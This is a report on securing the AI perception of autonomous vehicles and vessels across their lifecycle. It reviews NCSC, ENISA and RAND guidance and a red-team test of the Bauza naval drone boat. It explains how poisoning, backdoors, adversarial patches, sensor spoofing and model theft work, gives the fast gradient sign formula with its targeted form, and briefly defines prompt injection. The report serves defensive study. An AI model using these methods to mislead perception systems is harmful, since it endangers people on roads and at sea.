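# Protecting the AI in Autonomous Vehicles and Vessels from Attack: Principles from Design to Retirement

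## How autonomous vehicles and vessels work, and how attackers can mislead their AI

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus in which software does some or all of the driving. An autonomous vessel is a ship or boat in which software does some or all of the crew's work. Both rely on machine learning. Engineers train a model on labelled examples of objects such as pedestrians or buoys until it recognises new ones, instead of writing rules for recognising them. This allows attacks that would not work on ordinary software. Without touching the vehicle's computers, an attacker can cause errors by tampering with the training examples, sending false signals to the sensors, or changing what stands beside the road. Deliberate attempts to mislead a model in these ways are called adversarial attacks.

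Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on such attacks between 2021 and July 2024. They also point out that mathematicians can prove some cryptographic methods secure under stated conditions, but no such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Protection therefore requires many partial measures across the system's lifecycle: design, data collection and training, testing, deployment, monitoring and updating, and retirement.

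### Levels of autonomy

SAE International, which publishes the usual standard for cars, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. Level 1 software handles either steering or speed. Level 2 software handles both while the driver watches the road, and at Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a set area and under set conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere. Driverless robotaxis operate at Level 4. The level matters for security because it determines who can catch a mistake. A Level 2 driver can take back the wheel, but an empty robotaxi has nobody aboard to do so.

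The International Maritime Organization's *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of ship autonomy, which the United Nations shipping agency used in a 2021 review of its treaties. A degree-one ship has seafarers aboard and some automated processes. At degree two, people elsewhere control the ship but seafarers remain on board. At degree three, nobody is on board, and at degree four, the ship's own operating system makes the decisions.

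IMO has since changed its approach. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, requires a description of each function, stating whether it runs autonomously or remotely, who supervises it, and from where. These details may change during a voyage. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the voluntary Code starts on 1 July 2026, and a binding one is planned to start on 1 January 2032. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that a single label makes autonomy look more fixed than it is. That seems right for security too, because an attack affects a particular function, such as collision avoidance, and it matters whether a person is supervising that function at that moment.

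### From an observation to a movement

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles' perception, divides the vehicles' work into perception, planning and control.

Sensors come before all of these. A camera records an image. Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and builds a cloud of three-dimensional points from the reflections. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a processing step that filters these data and aligns them in time and space. This step often also combines the data into one picture of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

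A neural network then turns the image into a list of detections. Each detection has a box around the object, a label (here, "pedestrian") and a confidence score (say, 0.92). Planning software estimates the car's own position, predicts where the pedestrian is heading, and picks a path and speed. Control software converts that plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

Now suppose that a pattern on the pedestrian's coat lowers the score to 0.30, and that the system discards detections below 0.50. The pedestrian is removed from the list, so the planner computes a path for an empty road, the controller follows it accurately, and the car does not brake. Every component after the detector has worked as designed. Khan and colleagues trace this failure to an assumption throughout the chain that each module can rely on the output of the one before it. The same assumption lets a falsely detected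 obstacle cause a sudden stop. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can compensate for a single missed detection, so an attacker usually has to sustain the error, but only briefly, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second.

An uncrewed boat runs a similar chain more slowly. IMO's Code splits navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoidance of collisions and groundings, and route execution. Suppose the boat is under engine power and a sailing yacht is crossing from its left. The boat's camera and radar pick up the yacht. Ships also broadcast their identity, position and size by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but small yachts often carry no transmitter, so the boat depends heavily on its camera to label the yacht.

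At sea, a wrong label can matter as much as a missed object, because the collision regulations assign duties by type of vessel. A vessel under engine power normally gives way to one under sail. When two powered vessels are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its right gives way. Suppose an autonomous vessel under engine power is on a crossing course with a yacht under sail to its left. If the perception model labels the yacht a motorboat, the collision-avoidance software will treat the yacht as the vessel that must give way, and will hold course. The yacht's skipper will also hold course, expecting the engine-driven vessel to give way.

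An operator ashore might spot the mistake if the link is up. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, report that the naval drone boat Bauza can lose contact for long periods, when it must either drift or continue without an operator in control. IMO's Code also calls for predefined fallback states, which are safe states a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. But a confident wrong label does not trigger the fallback, because the data show an ordinary crossing with a motorboat, which does not appear to breach any limit.

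### Where each attack enters the lifecycle

The main kinds of attack differ in what the attacker needs access to, and therefore in when a defender has a chance to stop the attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data from which a model learns | Data collection and training, and any later update that retrains the model |
| Backdoor | Uses poisoning to plant a hidden response to a chosen trigger | Training; the trigger appears after deployment |
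| Evasion | Changes the input to a trained model | Deployment |
| Adversarial patch | Prints or projects a pattern that makes a model miss, invent or misread an object; a form of evasion | Deployment |
| Spoofing | Sends a sensor or receiver false signals that look real | Deployment |
| Model theft | Reconstructs a model from its answers, or copies it from hardware | Deployment and retirement |

Backdoors are hard to find by testing. Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker needs to control both some of the training data and some of the model's later inputs. The model can behave normally until it receives the trigger, so it will score well on a test set that lacks the trigger. In one study in Khan and colleagues' review, an attack on lane detection used traffic cones as the trigger, and a tester would have no particular reason to suspect a cone. Checking where the training data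 came from can catch backdoors that an accuracy test misses. So can checking where a ready-trained model came from, because a supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can plant a backdoor before the manufacturer receives the model.

Patch attacks require access only to the scene. Gupta and Passerone survey several that fooled vehicle perception systems. In one study, a printed pattern on a car's bonnet hid the car from a widely used object detector. In another, posters that blended into the road surface made detectors register objects that did not exist. Patterns resembling dirt on the road made a Level 2 steering system detect the lane lines too far to the left, and the car steered left to follow them. Such patterns must work at different distances and angles and in different light, so their designers optimise them over many simulated views instead of a single image.

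Spoofing feeds false signals to sensors without changing the physical scene. Lasers can add false points to a lidar point cloud, radio transmitters can create false radar targets or hide real ones, and false satellite signals can shift a vehicle's estimate of its position. Adding sensors makes some of these attacks harder, but attackers have found ways to deceive several sensors at once.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, 41 of which manipulated the raw sensor input. That count is poor evidence that poisoning is rare in practice, because it reflects what researchers chose to study and the review covered only attacks on perception. Most of the work also used recorded data or simulators, so a high attack success rate in a paper does not translate directly into a crash rate on the road.

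### What the attacker knows

Model theft does not damage the vehicle by itself, but it enables later attacks. Walter and colleagues distinguish an open-box attack, in which the attacker has complete access to the model's parameters, from a closed-box attack, in which the attacker has no access to its internals. (Many papers call these white-box and black-box attacks, and use grey-box for partial knowledge.) An attacker who steals the model can carry out open-box attacks. An attacker could also recover the model from a scrapped control computer that still holds it, which is one reason the lifecycle extends to retirement.

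Keeping a model's details secret gives only limited protection. An attacker who can submit inputs to a model and observe its answers can search for a damaging change by trial and error. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then use that attack on the real target. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) measured how well such attacks transfer between networks that read handwritten digits. Images built to fool one network caused a second, differently trained network to err 40.9 per cent of the time.

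Khan and colleagues found that most closed-box attacks on vehicles target cameras. Work on lidar and radar tends to assume an open box. Defenders should still test against open-box attacks, because these represent the worst case. They include attacks by an adaptive attacker, who knows both the model and the defence and designs the attack to defeat them.

### How small changes add up

The standard open-box method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Training adjusts a model so as to reduce a quantity J, the loss, which is large when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image so as to increase J:

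x' = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image and x' the altered one. For each pixel, the gradient ∇J gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus. Every pixel then moves by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss.

This formula pushes the model away from the right answer without choosing a particular wrong one. An attacker who wants a specific answer, such as "motorboat", computes J as though "motorboat" were correct and subtracts the change instead of adding it: x' = x − ε·sign(∇J). This lowers the loss for "motorboat", making that label more likely. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits later researchers with extending the method to chosen targets and to repeated steps.

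Tiny changes to an image can be enough to mislead a detector, as in this example of a linear model. Suppose a detector takes 100 pixels, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1, and adds up the results. It reports a pedestrian when the total is above 1.0, and a clean image scores 1.3. An attacker darkens every pixel by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel lowers the score by only 0.005, but together the 100 pixels lower it by 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5. The score falls to 0.8, and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian. If some weights were negative, the attacker would brighten those pixels instead, and the effects would still add up.

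Random noise of the same size usually has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.05, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieved. To lose the pedestrian, the score must fall by 0.3, which requires at least 80 of the 100 tosses to lower the score. That happens less than once in a billion tries. The gap widens as images grow, because the attacker's effect rises in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical random effect rises only with the square root of that number.

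For simple models this arithmetic is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but that argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of near-linearity and found that the original and altered images fell in different linear regions of the network, with significantly more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

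The attack still works on deep networks, but taking a single large step is crude. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites tests on a large photograph collection in which the error rate stayed between about 63 and 69 per cent as ε ranged from 2 to 32. Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Stopping the one-step version is therefore only weak evidence that a defence works.

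### Accidents and attacks

Safety engineering handles accidents by estimating how often things fail. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in a million encounters. Designers can then decide whether that is rare enough. Such estimates make sense for failures caused by fog, worn parts and ordinary software mistakes. Nobody had tried to deceive the Uber test car when it hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which is one of the failures Gupta and Passerone mention.

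Designers must assume that an attacker will look for rare failures and cause them deliberately. An engineer who tested the 100-pixel detector with random noise would record a failure rate below one in a billion. That rate would be correct for accidental failures, but an attacker can make the detector fail on the same image every time. The two sensors' failures are also no longer independent if one object can deceive both. Where a whole fleet runs the same model, a pattern that works on one car may well work on the rest.

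In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training a digit-reading network on images with random noise gave it almost no protection against deliberate attack. The original network misread 89.4 per cent of attacked images. Two versions trained with noise of similar size to the attack misread 86.2 and 90.4 per cent. Training on attacked images instead, a defence known as adversarial training, reduced the figure to 17.9 per cent.

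Attackers may use simple methods instead of searching for the mathematical worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Worst-case tests put an upper bound on the damage that an attacker with given powers could do, but they do not predict what the next attacker will try. A vehicle that resists elaborate patterns therefore also needs testing against a strip of tape or a cheap transmitter.

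### What makes a principle usable

Much guidance on AI security is true but too vague to carry out. For example, one of the design principles in IMO's Code is "Systems should be robust", which doesn't tell a shipbuilder what to do. A usable principle names a stage of the lifecycle, an action, who is responsible for it, and the evidence that it was done.

The Code contains better examples. An autonomous navigation system may not use or modify a voyage plan until the master, the person legally in charge of the ship, has verified and approved it. This rule specifies who must act, what they must do and when. To preserve evidence, a separate provision requires operators to keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and give them to investigators on request.

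Each element helps counter the attacks described above. The stage matters because a check at deployment comes too late to keep poisoned data out of training. Naming who is responsible matters because a vehicle's data, model and sensors may come from different companies, and each may assume another has done the checking. Evidence is needed because a backdoored model can behave just like a clean one until the trigger appears.

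"Test the model for robustness" can be rewritten on this pattern. Before each software release, the test team attacks the perception model with full knowledge of its parameters and defences. A named safety manager approves or blocks the release. The company records the model version, the attacks tried and how often each succeeded. The list of attacks may be the most valuable part of this record, but a busy team will be tempted to leave it out. Vassilev and colleagues describe one research team that bypassed 10 published methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences. If the record contained only the word "passed", the company could not tell, when a new attack appeared, whether its test had covered anything like it.

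## Security principles published for the whole life of an AI system

In 2021 two European Union bodies published security recommendations for the AI in cars. In 2022 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published *Principles for the security of machine learning*, a longer set of 16 principles for any system that contains machine learning. A revised edition, *Machine learning principles*, followed in May 2024 with 15. Both editions cover a system's whole life, from design to retirement.

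NCSC drew up the original principles by red teaming a generic machine-learning workflow, or looking for its weak points as an attacker would. Because the workflow was generic, the principles apply to a spam filter as much as to a boat's lookout camera. They do not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because engineers develop such models differently. A manufacturer that uses reinforcement learning to train driving software will need further guidance.

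### What NCSC asks for at each stage

The revised edition has between two and four principles for each stage.

| Stage | Action | Attack or weakness it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Teach everyone involved how machine-learning systems fail | Weaknesses that staff build in without knowing |
| Design | Work out what the whole system does if the model fails | Any attack that succeeds, including new ones |
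| Design | Review what the organisation publishes about its models | Attacks developed on a similar public model |
| Design | Examine the design as an attacker would, and review security before release | Known forms of evasion, poisoning and theft |
| Development | Check the origin of data, labels and ready-trained models | Poisoning and backdoors |
| Development | Protect the computers and storage that developers use | Theft of models and data, or tampering with them |
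| Development | Record every version of each dataset and model, and give each an owner | Tampering that looks like a routine update |
| Development | Choose a model no more complex than the task needs | Unreliable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs; hidden malicious code |
| Deployment | Limit what users can learn about the model from its answers | Model theft and closed-box evasion |
| Deployment | Log how people use the model, and investigate unusual activity | Attacks that rely on repeated queries |
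| Operation | Test a retrained model as if it were new | Poisoning through data collected in service |
| Operation | Filter or transform inputs before the model sees them | Evasion |
| Operation | Let outsiders report weaknesses, and share news of incidents | Attacks that somebody else discovers first |
| End of life | Destroy or archive models and data securely | Theft from scrapped equipment |
| End of life | Record lessons and share them | The same weakness in the next system |

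The most useful design step for a vehicle may be working out what happens when the model fails. NCSC asks designers to suppose that the model's error rate suddenly rises, and to consider how anyone would notice and what the rest of the system would do. It warns them not to rely on the model to reveal its own errors. If a detector misses a pedestrian, nothing in its output shows the mistake, so the warning must come from elsewhere. NCSC suggests if-then rules outside the model. For example, a car could slow down whenever several parked cars vanish from the detector's output from one frame to the next.

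Reviewing publicity can make an AI system harder to attack. Companies often build a detector by fine-tuning, which means taking a public model and training it further on their own images. If a company names that public model in a press release, an attacker can download it and use it as a substitute for the company's detector. The two models have a lot in common, so an attack developed on one is more likely to work on the other. NCSC also sees benefits in publishing research, and asks organisations to weigh them against this risk.

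Much of the advice for the development stage concerns the people who supply data, because labels determine what a model learns. A labeller who marks enough sailing yachts as motorboats could teach a vessel to expect yachts to give way. If a company cannot vet its labellers, NCSC recommends splitting the dataset so that nobody has access to all of it. The 2022 edition also suggests having several people label the same image and flagging any disagreement. Researchers have tested methods for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings. NCSC recommends these methods only as a last resort, for organisations that must use data they do not trust.

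Builders of perception systems will find it harder to keep their models simple. A model with too much capacity for its training data can behave unreliably on inputs the data did not cover, and attackers can hide malware in the spare capacity. NCSC therefore tells developers to try simple, interpretable methods first. But methods such as decision trees are poor at finding a swimmer in a camera image, so a boat's designers will probably still use a neural network. They could prune it by removing parts that contribute little. NCSC warns that pruning can reduce performance and that most of the evidence for it comes from research settings.

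The deployment advice suits online services better than vehicles. An online service can count a customer's queries and slow down anyone who sends thousands. An attacker who wants to study a car's detector can buy the car, or a spare control unit, and query it without the manufacturer seeing. NCSC warned in 2022 that access to one copy of a mass-produced model could yield an attack that works on every copy. A vehicle maker will probably gain more from making the model hard to extract from the onboard computer than from monitoring queries.

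Some operators may not realise that the advice on retraining applies to them. NCSC defines continual learning as any case in which data collected during operation affect the model's behaviour. A company that gathers footage from its boats all summer and retrains the detector each winter meets this definition. An attacker who knows the routine could place altered buoys where the boats will film them. NCSC advises tracing the new data to their source, testing the retrained model as a new one, and keeping the old version so that engineers can go back to it. This can be a lot of work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* notes that some systems produce several new versions a day, each needing a fresh security assessment.

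NCSC's example of filtering inputs is JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. In some cases, it can remove the tiny pixel changes that the fast gradient sign method makes, but it is unlikely to remove a poster-sized adversarial patch, which consists of large, visible shapes. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) argue more broadly in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* that traditional defences often counter only one type of attack.

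NCSC also suggests checking for inputs unlike anything in the training data. One method flags an image when the model's highest class probability is low. This can catch unfamiliar objects, but it would miss an attack that makes the model label a yacht "motorboat" with a probability of 0.95. NCSC claims only that such checks could detect adversarial attacks in some cases.

Erasing a model when a system is retired stops a thief from recovering it, but investigators may need it to explain a collision. The NCSC asks owners to consider how long they might have to defend decisions based on the model, and whether they would need its parameters, training data or logs to do so. A boat operator could erase the copy on board and keep one in secure storage ashore.

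### What changed between 2022 and 2024

The NCSC merged three pairs of principles and added two, which took the total from 16 to 15. The mergers changed little. For example, protecting the development environment and protecting the data stored there became one principle.

The additions matter more for vehicles. In 2022 the stage called "In operation" dealt only with continual learning, so a company whose detector never changed after delivery would have found little there. The new principles, on filtering inputs and handling incidents, apply to every model in use. The 2022 text already contained parts of both under other headings, with advice on unfamiliar inputs under model architecture and advice on reporting incidents under logging. The revision also recommends that organisations consent to security researchers publishing the weaknesses they find, which could help a carmaker learn of a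 new patch attack from a researcher before an attacker uses it.

In an announcement excerpted in Cyber Tzar's *Machine learning security principles updated* (2024), NCSC said it had updated the principles to reflect recent developments, including risks to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Attackers can mislead these models by prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into the text a model processes.

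The new focus makes the revised edition less useful to makers of vehicles and vessels. In 2022 NCSC illustrated its advice on requirements with a system that receives uncontrolled inputs and could fail catastrophically, and suggested adversarial training for it. That description fits a car's camera well. The revised edition uses a chat assistant as its example instead. NCSC also dropped a remark that people who label data for an autonomous vehicle need different vetting from those who label data for research, and a suggestion to combine models with different architectures so that they are less likely to fail together. This advice still holds, so both editions are worth reading for a vehicle maker.

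The revised edition also drops the 2022 table that showed which principles were most relevant to machine-learning practitioners, senior decision makers and IT security staff. The table was an imperfect guide. It assigned logging to all three groups but the study of failure modes to only the first and last, although senior decision makers would presumably have to approve a boat's response to failure. The revised edition does say more clearly that every dataset and model should have an owner, preferably someone who helped to create it.

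### Trials at sea and recommendations for cars

Unlike NCSC, which worked from a generic workflow, a team at the University of Plymouth derived principles from attacks on real vessels. For *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), the team collected data with the university's autonomous fleet and evaluated attacks in the vessels' normal surroundings. Several attacks worked, with effects of varying severity. The abstract mentions a set of principles for reducing threats throughout the AI lifecycle, but does not list them or give their number.

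Drawing on the trials, the later papers also report that attacks and defences often behave differently at sea than in a laboratory. Walter and colleagues say that changing light, reflections and other vessels strongly affect whether an attack works. They also note that many published attacks target models that classify a whole, low-resolution image, whereas a boat needs a detector that finds several objects in a large one. The difference could help either the attacker or the defender, since glare might spoil a printed pattern or defeat a filter that worked on clean laboratory images. A boat builder therefore cannot use laboratory results alone to decide which attacks to ignore or which defences to trust. The trials support testing at sea, but the abstract gives no success rates to show how large the difference is.

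The recommendations for cars are older and less detailed. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, written in 2021 by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes example attacks on a model that recognises traffic signs. In one scene, the model correctly detected two signs, but after the researchers altered the image's pixels, it detected more than 100 with high confidence. In another test, a pattern resembling a sticker made the model read "keep right" as "priority road".

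The first recommendation from Dede and colleagues was to validate models and data repeatedly throughout the lifecycle, because a car's models change as manufacturers update them. They also asked the industry to set AI security policies for the whole supply chain, build AI into existing cybersecurity processes, prepare for incidents, and train more specialists. NCSC later made most of the same recommendations. Dede and colleagues add that an automotive expert, a machine-learning expert and a cybersecurity expert should work together on design, implementation and deployment. A machine-learning specialist may know that a patch can hide a buoy without knowing which buoy marks the only safe channel.

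When they wrote, the known attacks came from theory, laboratories and controlled experiments. They expected this to change as more automated vehicles reached the roads, and recommended that companies rehearse their response to attacks before then.

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, sorts protective measures into 15 families and four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. Eleven of the families appear at every stage, including supply-chain security, which NCSC treats mainly as a development task. RAND's arrangement suits a vehicle better, because every software update is another delivery from a supplier. The guide has no separate stage for retirement, but places decommissioning under both design and operation. Designers who plan for decommissioning can, for instance, choose hardware whose storage can be erased reliably.

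RAND based its general description of an AI system largely on generative AI and other neural networks, with model weights that companies publish, run on their own premises or host in the cloud. Its guide is therefore strong on access control and model theft, but the description does not cover attacks such as a printed pattern on a quayside.

### Buying a detector for a boat

Suppose a company runs uncrewed survey boats and decides to buy a model that a supplier has already trained to detect vessels, buoys and swimmers. The company could turn the published advice into the following plan, in which the job titles are only examples.

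| Stage | Action | Person responsible | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Decide what the boat does if the detector misses or mislabels something | Operations manager | Failure scenarios, with the response to each |
| Purchase | Find out where the data, labels and any parent model came from | Purchasing manager | List of components and a signed model file |
| Testing | Attack the detector through the boat's own camera, at sea | Head of testing | Attacks, conditions and success rates |
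| Deployment | Restrict access to the onboard computer and log detections | Security engineer | Access list and logs |
| Operation | Repeat the tests after each update and keep the previous version | Owner of the model | Results for each version |
| Retirement | Erase the onboard copy and archive another ashore | Security engineer | Proof of erasure and location of the archive |

Buying the detector is the hardest step to get right, because the buyer did not see the training. NCSC recommends a machine-learning bill of materials, which lists the third-party and open-source components in a product. For this detector, it should list the public model the supplier started from and the image collections the supplier added. An entry such as "various web images" would justify asking more questions or choosing another supplier.

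The buyer should then check the model file itself, using the hashes and digital signatures that NCSC recommends. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and altering the file almost certainly changes the hash. If the buyer's hash matches the supplier's, nobody has altered the model in between, provided that the supplier's hash reached the buyer safely. A digital signature gives that assurance by tying the file to a secret key that only the supplier should hold. These checks would help against a trick NCSC describes, in which researchers altered a language model and uploaded it to a public library disguised as a clean copy of a popular one.

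Neither check can show that the supplier's original model was clean. If someone poisoned the images before training, the supplier will unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and the hash will still match. The buyer would need evidence about the training data to reduce that risk, and even then could not rule it out.

The file could also attack the buyer's computer, even if the detector works well, because some model formats allow a file to run code when software loads it. NCSC advises scanning model files for malicious code. The company could also open the file first on a computer not connected to the boat.

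The next step is testing. The supplier's accuracy figures probably come from its own images, perhaps taken from a ship's bridge in good weather, but the survey boat's camera sits close to the water and gets spray on its lens. After the Plymouth trials, the company has good reason to run both ordinary tests and attacks from the boat. The advice from Dede and colleagues would also have the contract require the supplier to give notice of every update, so that the company can repeat the tests before installing it.

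The company also needs to limit what it expects from the supplier. A supplier can describe the detector's weaknesses, but it does not know whether the boat will work beside a busy ferry route or on an empty reservoir. Only the operator can decide whether the boat should stop, slow down or call for help when detections become unreliable. NCSC similarly asks for expertise in the whole system as well as in machine learning.

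### Whether anyone can check the principles

Critics often say NCSC's work is too general. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, described the 2022 principles as a "direction of travel" rather than specific instructions. NCSC states in both editions that the principles are not a checklist or a framework for grading a system.

The wording of the goals supports the criticism. Of the 55 goals in the revised edition, 23 begin with the words "You understand", including all four goals for the supply chain. If an inspector asked the survey company's purchasing manager whether she understands her supply chain, she could truthfully say yes without having checked any files.

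NCSC's notes on implementation are much easier to check. They recommend recording who changed a dataset and when, keeping hashes of trained models, and being able to return to an earlier version. An inspector can ask an engineer to restore last month's detector and see whether it works. The principles can therefore be partly checked, but each organisation has to choose the evidence and name the people responsible, as in the plan for the boat.

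The people who have to follow such guidance have asked for more detail. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a presentation on a later UK code, summarises a consultation that drew 123 responses. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent, but respondents mainly asked for more guidance on how to implement them. The UK Government responded with its *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which lists NCSC's machine-learning principles among its references.

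Even a very precise rule can guarantee only that security work was done, not that it will stop every attack. Infosecurity Magazine reported in 2022 that the NCSC considers machine learning hard to secure partly because a model may face billions of possible inputs, which makes it almost impossible to verify its behaviour on all of them. An inspector can confirm that the survey company attacked its detector in 40 ways and recorded the results, but cannot confirm that a 41st attack would fail.

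General principles can still help testers fix the weaknesses they find. Walter and colleagues drew on NCSC's 2022 principles for this purpose when they designed their red-teaming framework for AI, which they tried on a naval drone boat. If a test shows that a patch hides a buoy, a broad list helps the tester see that the remedy might lie in the training data, the input filter or the boat's response to a missing buoy.

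### Deciding what to do first

The NCSC arranges its principles by stage and does not rank them by importance, so a small boat company that can afford only three measures this year gets little help in choosing them. Dede and colleagues do not rank their five recommendations either.

NCSC's reply is that effort should be proportionate to risk. In 2022 it told organisations to assess the risk and consequences of a compromise in their own application, then apply the principles "proportionately". In the revised edition, it also tells them to consider their own uses and likely attackers. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. If the survey company's boat weighs 50 kilograms and works on a closed reservoir, a missed object might only dent the hull. On a ferry, the same detector could put hundreds of passengers at risk, so a single ranking could not be right for both.

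Proportionality determines how much effort goes into security more than where that effort goes. It also leaves the risk assessment to the organisation that would save money by finding a low risk, which is one argument for binding rules. The assessment is also difficult because engineers have no record they can use to estimate how often someone will attack a survey boat. The consequences of an attack are easier to judge than its likelihood, so they should carry more weight.

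RAND ranked security controls by how much it estimated each could reduce risk. It calculated the estimates as a weighted sum, using lists of threats from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and BIML, a machine-learning security institute.

A made-up example shows how much such a ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a company selling AI over the internet gives model theft a weight of 5, tampering with the model 3, and adversarial patches 1. Access control helps against theft and tampering, so it scores 5 + 3 = 8. Testing with physical patches scores only 1. The survey company might reverse the weights for theft and patches, because it fears a collision more than a copied model. Access control then scores 1 + 3 = 4, and testing ranks above it with 5. This simple scoring also gives a control full credit for every threat it addresses, even if it stops only a tenth of the attacks.

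RAND presents its order as a starting point and notes that an organisation's risks may differ. For a boat or a car, the first change should be to give physical attacks on sensors more weight.

The survey company could also put first the steps it cannot take later. It should start with the contract, because the supplier has less reason to reveal the training data or promise notice of updates once it has been paid. Next, the company should design how the boat responds to a failed detector. That response can limit the harm from attacks nobody has thought of yet, and it is cheaper to design before the boat is built. Sea trials should follow, to show which weaknesses matter on this boat. Input filters can wait until after the trials, because the company needs the results to know which attacks the filters would have to stop.

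## A security test of a naval drone boat, from training data to sea trials

Walter and colleagues knew of no published framework for testing the security of a working vessel's AI, so they wrote their own, RED-AI. They tried it on Bauza, an experimental boat that the University of Plymouth operates with the Royal Navy. The test ran from the developers' software libraries to trials at sea, where the team used a weakness they had found ashore to carry out their most damaging attack.

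### How Bauza decides whether to stop

Bauza is an uncrewed diesel-electric boat that supports anti-submarine work by lowering probes into the water to measure sound, temperature and pressure. An operator ashore controls it through a Starlink satellite link, often while the boat is out of sight.

When the link fails, a program called the dropout protection module takes over. It uses a forward-facing camera and a detector built from YOLOv8, an open-source model for finding objects in images, which the developers trained further on marine scenes. If the detector finds no contacts (vessels or other objects), the boat continues its mission. If it finds one, the boat loiters, which means it stops travelling and waits for the operator to reconnect. While the link works, the same detector adds boxes and confidence scores to the operator's video.

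This rule makes some wrong labels harmless. In *Securing our oceans*, Tam shows a warship that a detector labelled as a person after an attack. Bauza would still stop after that error, because it stops for people too. To cause a collision, an attacker must keep the detector from reporting any contact. Delaying the mission is easier, since a lasting false contact would keep the boat stopped until the link returns. Walter and colleagues point out that a later version might ignore harmless objects such as seabirds. An attacker could then cause a collision by making the detector label a tanker as a bird.

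### The steps of RED-AI

RED-AI starts with an agreement between the testers and the owner. They settle whether the test covers the whole lifecycle or only the finished model, what is off limits, whom to call if something goes wrong, and how the testers will disclose what they find. They also decide whether to attack the real system, a simulator or a physical copy.

The team worked on Bauza in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a marine equipment laboratory. They judged it unsafe to let a poisoned model steer a large, heavy boat in a busy port, so for risky trials they used Yellow Tin, a much smaller boat running the same detector, and kept manual control of the throttle. This was a sensible substitution, but the distance at which an attack succeeds on Yellow Tin may not apply to Bauza, because a smaller boat probably carries its camera lower and stops sooner.

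Next, the testers search public sources, read internal documents and talk to staff. They use what they learn to build a threat model, an account of how someone might attack the system and to what effect. With the threat model, they don't have to try every known attack, most of which could never reach the system.

During the evaluation, the evaluators try plausible attacks, with and without knowledge of the model's internals. They then describe how someone might use the successful attacks and rank these scenarios by how easy the attack is, what the attacker gains and how much harm follows. In one scenario, an attacker waits until a large autonomous ship reaches a narrow channel, then hides another vessel from its detector so that the two collide and block the channel.

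The testers' report lists weaknesses and suggested remedies, along with anything they had to assume or could not examine fully. After the owner makes changes, the testers attack again. Walter and colleagues advise repeating the test periodically as new attacks appear. Their published account of Bauza omits the report to the owner and the retest, so it gives no evidence that any remedy worked on the boat.

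### Weaknesses ashore

The team's first findings were known flaws in software libraries and had little to do with machine learning. The team listed the libraries common in this kind of development and looked them up in the US national database of known vulnerabilities. Two of the listed flaws are rated "critical" and could let an attacker run code on a developer's computer. Updates would fix most of the flaws. Most also either would not affect the model after deployment or involved features that the developers did not use.

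Gaps in record-keeping may be harder to close. The Marine Station, which runs the boat, had not listed the module in its own software records, so it could easily leave the module out of a future security update. The team found no policy or risk assessment for attacks on AI. They also criticised the version control, data storage and logging.

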